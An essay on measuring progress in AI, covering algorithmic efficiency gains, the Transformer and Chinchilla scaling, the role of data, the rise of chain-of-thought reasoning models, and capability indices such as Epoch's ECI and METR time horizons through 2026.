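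L = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. The two exponential terms represent algorithmic progress, so the equation assumes that progress is smooth.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, that is a gain of about 22,000-fold. They modelled the Transformer as a one-off improvement and estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress, so most of the 22,000-fold gain came from other sources.

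They were cautious about the larger figure, since no pair of models in their data showed a gain anywhere near 22,000. They also warned that some innovations might help large models much more than small ones. Equations in which the exponents α and β changed over time fitted almost as well, so they could not tell from the data whether progress had come steadily or from a change in how models scale.

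### Small improvements that do not multiply

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They began with ablations, changing one part of a modern Transformer at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The model was small, with 3.6 million parameters.

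| Improvement | Gain when tested alone |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW in place of an older method of adjusting the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each unit | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | less than 1.05 |

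Researchers usually assume that such gains multiply, so that a twofold gain and a threefold gain together make a sixfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by undoing four refinements at once, which produced roughly the Transformer of 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gave an expected difference of a factor of 3.55, but the measured difference was a factor of 1.33. When they compared an LSTM with the modern Transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

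They explain the shortfall by comparing the network to a car. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Swapping only the engine therefore exaggerates how much engines have improved. Swapping one part of a network may exaggerate that part's improvement in the same way, because researchers have adjusted the parts to one another.

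Some improvements were hard to test in such a small model, so the team took estimates from other studies. These were a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, up to 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these, the total was only about 76, which left a factor of almost 300 to explain.

### A gain that grows with compute

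Gundlach and colleagues explain this by proposing that the gain varies with compute. They define it as a function f(C), such that a model trained by the old method with compute C does as well as one trained by the new method with compute C / f(C). They call the improvement scale-invariant if f(C) is the same for every C, and scale-dependent if it changes with C.

To estimate the function for the Transformer, they trained a series of LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

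L − 1.9 = k × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of how unpredictable the text is in itself, a loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The 2017-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements had hardly changed it. Setting the losses of the LSTM and the modern Transformer equal gives

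f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

The gain therefore almost doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. Over the short range measured in the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 levels of compute gives a gain of about 77 times.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model. Because gains of this kind multiply, the researchers used logarithms to divide the credit.

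| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| The Chinchilla correction, a better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant improvements, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The first two account for 88% of the log gain. The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated. A developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP of compute would have gained about 20-fold from the same ideas.

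One old idea can therefore look like years of steady progress. Suppose a developer adopted the Transformer in 2017, never changed it, and trained a new model every year with 4.1 times the compute of the previous one, which is the average growth for notable models. The developer's algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with the 2017 Transformer. Both measurements would be correct, so a rate of algorithmic progress means little unless the method of comparison is also given.

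It also weakens an argument by Ho and colleagues, who doubted that the Transformer was pivotal and later advances were minor, because the rate of progress did not clearly fall after its release. If the Transformer's gain grows with compute, the rate need not fall, even if nobody discovers anything else.

### The Chinchilla correction

The second scale-dependent improvement corrected a mistake in how developers split compute between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of text, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a developer with ten times the compute use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues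 at DeepMind concluded that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

Later researchers traced the error to details of Kaplan's experiments. The models were small, the team left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, and every run had a warm-up period of the same length. None of this made much difference at the time. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute that a developer would save by switching from the first rule to the second. It gives the following gains:

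| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | about 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | about 1.2 |
| 10²² | about 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | about 18 |

A developer following the wrong rule lost almost nothing in training runs of up to about 10²⁰ FLOP. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests two reasons why the error lasted. It mattered little until training runs became huge, and researchers found it soon afterwards. Finding it was also expensive, because it required training many large models with different ratios of parameters to training text.

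The size of the benefit is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate it at between 2 and 4 for the largest models of their time, lower than the formula suggests. Gundlach and colleagues also had to assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule until 2022, and for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule the developers used.

### Five orders of magnitude

Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 study, agreed in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that scale-dependence was probably important, but objected to the extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the first version of the new study drew conclusions about models trained with 10²³ FLOP. The way the gain depends on scale might change over that range.

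In the study's own sensitivity tests, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, even with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP. In the first version, from November 2025, the total for 2023 was 6,930, about twice the revised figure. The share of the gain credited to each innovation has changed less. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the first version by the laboratory that produced it, attributes 91% of the gain at 2025 compute to the same two innovations.

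The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and hardly anyone has since done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might narrow the gap. But they trained both networks on passages of only 128 tokens, which may have hidden part of the Transformer's advantage. According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Transformers scale better because they make use of long contexts.

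Other evidence supports at least the direction of the result. Hernandez and Brown directly compared systems from 2014 and 2017, and found that the 2017 system, the Transformer, needed 61 times less compute to reach the same score in English-to-French translation. This is close to the factor of 77 that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate. Researchers have also found that Transformers improve faster than LSTMs in speech recognition as compute grows.

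More improvements may depend on scale than the study allowed for. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute. The studies disagree about the size of the gain (7 at 10²² FLOP in one, 20 at 10²⁰ in the other), but both estimates are well above the constant 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

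Larger experiments could settle much of this. There are too few past models with known training compute to settle it from historical data. Epoch AI's estimate that compute requirements fall sixfold a year assumes the same rate at every scale, because there isn't enough data to test anything else.

### Better data

Another objection is that all these studies attribute progress to algorithms when it came from data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture and training method as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included a lot of artificial text about mathematics, code and general knowledge, much of it similar to the test questions.

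Millidge admitted to having no detailed evidence and proposed training old and new designs on old and new data to see whether design or data makes more difference. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did this with a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. At the largest compute budget, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so a better dataset helped old and new recipes about equally.

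This result and Gundlach and colleagues' limit of a factor of 3 for data can both be right, because the two studies measured different things. Patel and Han's oldest recipe was GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so their experiment doesn't cover the largest item in Gundlach's table. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed collection of web text. Data chosen to teach school mathematics may greatly improve a model's test scores while doing little for its predictions of ordinary web pages.

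Estimates of yearly progress fit this explanation fairly well. Estimates based on loss are about 2-fold for Gundlach and colleagues and 3-fold for Ho and colleagues, while those based on test scores tend to be higher. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, compared the models that reached various scores with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025, and estimated progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Such estimates also include some of the benefit of post-training, however, so data doesn't account for all of the difference.

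The benefit of better data may also depend on scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste. A very large model may do better with more text of lower quality than with many repetitions of the best text. If so, the gain from filtering shrinks as compute grows, and their factor of 12 would be too high for the largest models. They did not test artificial data or text written by experts, which might have the opposite effect. Companies now spend heavily on both. Ho considers data the better explanation for the most recent progress, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

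### Many small multipliers

People who train the largest models describe something closer to a steady stream of improvements. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers". Many are small (about 1.2x), some are medium-sized (about 2x), and occasionally one is about 10x. He guessed that together they came to about 4x a year.

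There are many small improvements. *LeRoPE* (2026), for example, describes a version of rotary encoding whose settings the model learns during training. It reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.03 to 1.05. Halving the compute would take about 18 improvements of that size if their gains multiplied perfectly, and the ablations suggest they don't.

Byrnes finds Amodei's rate hard to believe. Over seven years, 4-fold a year would compound to about 16,000-fold, all of it since the Transformer. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total perhaps 10-fold. Amodei did say the rate had probably risen since 2020, when a team of his estimated 1.68-fold a year, so it may be unfair to apply 4-fold to all seven years. Byrnes replies that Amodei's description still seems to imply a total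 in the thousands.

Part of the disagreement may be about how gains are counted. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed. The company buys more chips, they have trouble exchanging data, and the figure falls to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%, a real improvement by a factor of 1.5. But anyone who already counted the new chips as running at 60% will count that gain twice. Improvements of this kind are also limited, since a chip can't run at more than 100% of its theoretical speed.

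Byrnes checked the overall account against nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy built to match GPT-2. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, a saving of about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests that this could consist of

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (more efficient code) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that the account is possible. They are still a useful warning when reading other estimates of algorithmic progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit algorithmic progress with cutting the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold since 2019. Gundlach and colleagues would be badly wrong about how little has changed since the Transformer if learning methods alone had achieved that, but the figure is much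 less of a problem for them if it includes faster code and better data.

One survey of finished models gives Amodei some support. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Improvements shared across the industry reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 in less than two years, or close to 4-fold a year. But this is again a test on which better data help. The training compute of the best model rose about 5,000-fold over the same period, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

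Byrnes had no experience training language models, as the essay acknowledges, while Amodei can see methods Anthropic has never published. Gundlach and colleagues could test only public methods, and none later than 2023. Unpublished improvements may therefore account for some of the difference, but the public evidence gives little reason to think they amount to thousands.

### A few large ideas or many small ones

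A few large ideas probably account for most of the progress in reducing loss on a fixed body of text, and the Transformer is by far the largest. Its advantage over LSTMs grew even within the narrow range of the experiments, and the translation result is independent evidence of how large the step was in 2017. When the same researchers combined the later refinements, the total gain was very small. The 88% figure is much less certain, because it depends on extrapolating curves far beyond the data.

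Since 2019, test scores have improved mostly through many small steps. Better data seem to have contributed more than better model designs, at least in small models. The data improved through years of work on collecting, extracting and filtering text, with no single idea comparable to the Transformer.

Small improvements also mattered in a way that these gains don't measure. Patel and Han argue that most work on models was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. Large training runs can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long. FlashAttention, for instance, computes attention faster without changing the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1 by definition. Without such work, developers could not have trained the large models in which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM reached a factor of hundreds.

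Large ideas are also harder to recognise when their benefits depend on scale. A researcher with a small budget may see only a modest benefit from a method that would help a hundred times more in a large model. Conversely, many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (reported by Ho). A small experiment is therefore weak evidence either way. But as budgets grow, an idea like the Transformer becomes hard to miss. Forethought argues that even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM today, because it might still be 100 times as efficient, rather than 1,000 times.

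## From chain of thought to reasoning models

Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It cost almost nothing to try, unlike the Transformer, whose full advantage appeared only in models that were expensive to train. Ordinary users were among the first to notice that chain of thought helped. Its largest effect came four years later, when OpenAI and then the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models to reason this way at length.

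### Asking for the steps

In the summer of 2020, some early users of GPT-3, including players of the text adventure AI Dungeon, found that the model was better at arithmetic when a character in the story explained each step. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) described the trick more generally in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They suggested following a question with the words "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

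Chain of thought works partly because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If the answer has to come first, all the work has to fit into that one calculation. Writing out the steps first gives the model another round of calculation for every token, and it can use the earlier results because they are now part of its input.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". A model fine-tuned to evaluate polynomials got about 51% right with a scratchpad and 32% without one. Two months later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a large model didn't need this training. They put eight solved problems in the input, with the reasoning written out, and the model imitated them. The table gives the results for Google's PaLM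 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

| PaLM's parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The prompt more than tripled the largest model's score but didn't improve the smallest model's. Wei and colleagues also tested why it worked, using another Google model, LaMDA. It got 6.5% right with ordinary examples and 14.3% with examples that included reasoning. When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, it scored 6.4%, so extra tokens alone didn't help. When it gave its reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%. The benefit evidently came from having useful steps to work from.

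Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then dropped the examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, they added "Let's think step by step" to each question, which raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems. Reynolds and McDonell's earlier sentence scored 72.2% in the same test, so anyone who used it with a good enough model could already have had most of the gain. Later that year, ReAct put the same kind of reasoning inside an agent loop.

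### What training added

Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can only draw on behaviour the model has already learned. Most worked solutions in ordinary text leave out the false starts, so a model trained to imitate them has few examples of how to notice a mistake.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues took a first step towards such practice in *STaR* (2022). They had a model attempt problems with a chain of thought, trained it on the chains that led to correct answers, and repeated the process. The model had only 6 billion parameters, and prompting it to reason barely improved its score on GSM8K, which stayed at about 3%. After this training it scored 10.7%, almost twice its score after training on the answers alone.

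OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to chains of thought on a much larger scale. It released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and reported results for the stronger o1 the same day, in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% on a single attempt. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent answering each problem. OpenAI did not publish the training method.

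DeepSeek did, in January 2025. It began with the pretrained version of its V3 model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. For each question the model produced a group of attempts. Each attempt received a reward r, which gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning in the right format. The training procedure then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

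advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Leaving the format aside, suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are correct and the reward is 1 or 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from them, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

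This first version, R1-Zero, was not shown how to reason, but its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches. The same ability to repair errors makes an agent loop useful on long tasks, although R1-Zero had no outside feedback while reasoning. The released model, R1, also learned from some written examples, mainly to make its reasoning easier to read.

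It is less clear whether the training taught the models to do anything they could not do before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models by giving them many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the original pretrained models solved at least as many problems. This evidence, which covers fairly small public models, suggests that training mostly made models more reliable at reasoning they could already do. That is still a large practical gain, since a user rarely knows which of several hundred answers is correct.

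Reasoning models combined two existing ideas. People had been asking language models to work through problems step by step since 2020, and OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT. Combining the two was an obvious idea by 2022, and the hard part was making it work at scale.

### Two ways to measure general ability

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text. Writing out steps doesn't lower it, so the effect of reasoning shows up only in tests of what models can do. A single test is useful only for a short time, because early models all score near zero and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon address this problem in different ways.

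Epoch AI assumes that each model m has a capability C and each benchmark b has a difficulty D, and that the score depends on the difference:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The slope α_b determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model 2 units above it scores 88%, and one 5 units above it scores 99%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The capabilities of two models that never took the same test can then be compared, if other models link their tests.

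The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, and the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method also reduces ability to one number, although models have different strengths. For instance, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

METR's formula has the same shape but gets the difficulty of a task from people. If t is the time a skilled person needs, then

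P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. METR runs each task six times and fits h and β to the results. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that every two-hour task is a coin toss. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours in METR's first estimate, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

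Epoch AI's capability scores agree fairly well with METR's time horizons. Epoch found that the scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The fitted formula gives a time horizon of about 8 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three hours for GPT-5, while METR's estimates at the time were 19 minutes and 2.3 hours.

METR (2026) revised its estimates in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. The first six rows of the table come from that revision, and the last from Lee.

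| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.7 hours | 58 minutes to 2.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
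| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because the best models failed very few of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the figure for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* says Claude Mythos Preview set the next record at roughly 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered this set of tasks unreliable. In November METR released an update with much longer tasks.

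METR (2026) calculates that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Even the measured rate of progress depends on the tasks. With the old set, the horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023, and with the new one every 131 days. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the trend became steeper although the models had not changed.

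### A jump and a steeper slope

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index combining several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant pace |
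| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models, with any jump and any change of slope |
| Line with an optional break | A constant pace, or one change at a date chosen from the data |
| Log-augmented line | A very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | A pace that itself rises steadily |
| Power law | Growth as a fixed power of time |
| Exponential | A pace that rises by a constant percentage |
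| Hyperbolic | Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date |

The researchers judged each curve on data it hadn't seen, because a flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly. They fitted the curves to the early models, measured the errors in predicting later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated this. Their main criterion, chosen beforehand, was the average error over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, in case frequent releases made progress look faster, and checked whether leaving out a single model changed which curve predicted best.

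Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and the curve that did best across those three separated reasoning models from other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. Epoch AI also knew about reasoning models when it chose the curves, and testing them on later data doesn't fully protect against that kind of hindsight.

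A single straight line fit the fourth measure, WeirdML, best. Developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on tests like this one, which allows few attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from September 2026, fitted separate lines to the record-setting models of each kind. The best reasoning models had gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, and the best other models had gained 6 points a year up to February 2025. The fitted lines allow a rough calculation of the jump in years of progress. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the other was at 132.6. The slower line rises by 6.4 points a year before rounding, so

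(137.3 − 132.6) / 6.4 ≈ 0.7 years

The initial jump was worth about nine months of progress, compared with three years for AlexNet, and was far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The faster progress that followed mattered more. By June 2026, the trend line for reasoning models was about 18 points above where the old trend would have been, and less than 5 of those points came from the initial jump.

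### How much of it was reasoning?

The cleanest comparison is between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, because they share the same pretrained model. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points, or about a year of progress at the earlier rate. The intervals for the two scores don't overlap. DeepSeek also used some output from an early R1 model to train the released V3, so the full effect of reasoning training may be larger.

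Early reasoning training greatly improved mathematics, but it did not immediately produce better agents. On long software tasks, METR originally estimated time horizons of 18 minutes for V3 and 27 for R1, well within each other's error bars. It also estimated 22 minutes for o1-preview and 30 for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released a month later, which was not a reasoning model.

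The dates are also a problem, because the earlier Epoch AI analysis placed the ECI's acceleration, from about 8 points a year to 15, at 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Even the 90% interval, March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ends before the release. The same method applied to METR's time horizon gave a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

The method may explain much of the discrepancy. The earlier analysis required the two lines to meet at the break, which rules out a jump. If there was a jump in September 2024, the best fit under that requirement would place the break earlier. In Epoch AI's later data, the line for reasoning models, extended backwards, would cross the other line around February 2024. An early date for the break is therefore compatible with a jump that September.

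The scores of the other models are harder to explain away. The top score among them rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points over the following year, to GPT-4.5. Their average gain of 6 points a year combines a flat year with a fast one. If the fast year is the right comparison, reasoning models have improved only about a quarter faster than the others. The 2023 scores have wide error bars, so the contrast between the two years may be exaggerated, but something besides the release of o1 was evidently improving models in 2024.

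Some of that improvement may have come from the same source. Epoch AI warns that the division between reasoning and other models isn't clean, because several changes arrived within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning in post-training, models began to write long chains of thought, and companies used more compute for each answer. A model without a long chain of thought could still benefit from the extra reinforcement learning, or from training on the output of reasoning models. Historical scores aren't enough to separate these effects, but a developer could do so by training copies of one model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and limiting the length of each copy's chain of thought.

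More recent progress may have another cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025 came from the company's use of its own AI in research, and that greater computing power did not explain it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The record-setting public models stayed close to one straight line on the ECI until June 2026, with little sign of a second break in the trend by then.

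The measures probably exaggerate how general the acceleration was. The three that sped up all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's original tasks were scored automatically, never involved working with anyone else, and seldom carried a penalty for mistakes. These conditions suit reinforcement learning as well as testing.

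Models have improved less evenly at work that is harder to check. When METR asked models to grade philosophical arguments for its November update, the models did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard expected of an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that agents at OpenAI could manage with 80% success grew much more slowly than the trend would predict.

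The improvement in mathematics and programming is still real, but a slope two to three times steeper describes those subjects better than it describes AI as a whole.

### Who noticed, and when

The idea was public from 2020, and researchers took it seriously by early 2022, when Wei and colleagues had quantitative results. People inside OpenAI saw the potential of training models to use it before outsiders could. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some of them thought a project called Q*, which could solve school mathematics problems, might be a breakthrough. In July 2024 it reported that the project had continued under the name Strawberry. Strawberry later became o1.

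OpenAI presented o1 as a new kind of model and restarted its numbering at 1 to signal this. The company had an interest in making that claim, but others soon agreed, including the forum writer who had called agents underwhelming in June 2024. A much wider public noticed reasoning models in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download. A week later, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Investors were reacting more to R1's apparently low cost than to its way of reasoning.

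The change of slope took longer to detect. In August 2025, nearly a year after o1-preview, Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the time horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 before that. Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring the horizon to eight hours by then, and concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps. Epoch AI first analysed the break using scores up to December 2025, and compared the eight curves in April 2026, 19 months after the first reasoning model.

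## The frontier models of 2026: new abilities from better text prediction

People knew about chain of thought for four years before it had its largest effect. With Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public, outsiders saw the model's abilities first and still don't know which ideas produced them.

Anthropic measured the effect with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the company's chart, Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Earlier Claude models had gained 15.7 points a year, so AI Impacts' method gives

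8 / 15.7 ≈ 0.5 years, or 6 months of progress

6 − 2 months elapsed = 4 months

That jump is small compared with AlexNet's three years, but a lasting change of slope would matter more. Anthropic estimated the new slope from two starting points. The line from Opus 4.5 rises by 28.8 points a year, almost twice the old rate, and the line from Opus 4.6 rises by 67.4 points a year, more than four times the old rate. Mythos Preview largely determined both lines because so few models had come out since either starting point.

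In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that a single result could be a fluke. Anthropic's models had also been behind on the index, so the company may just have caught up. Or it may have increased training compute by an unusual amount and brought later gains forward. Todd calculated that Mythos Preview should have a time horizon of around 40 hours. METR estimated about 16 hours, but that was at the limit of what its tasks could then measure, so its estimate is weak evidence against his figure.

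Anthropic's index is also hard to compare with the public one. According to a web page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. The case for a steeper trend became much stronger only in the autumn, when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models.

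In its system card, the technical report on the model, Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. The researchers involved confirmed in interviews with the company that AI had not helped them significantly, but Anthropic kept the details secret. In November its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended a similar decision about later models. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that explaining what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster.

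### What perplexity measures

OpenAI has published more about what changed in its own models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most surprising new abilities come from progress on one thing, predicting text. The company tracks this with perplexity, which depends on the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next:

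log-perplexity = average of −ln p(next token)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose two models read a line of code that begins "for i in range".

| Next token | Probability, model A | −ln p | Probability, model B | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| i | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| in | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| range | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| **Log-perplexity (average)** | | **1.11** | | **0.74** |
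| **Perplexity** | | **3.0** | | **2.1** |

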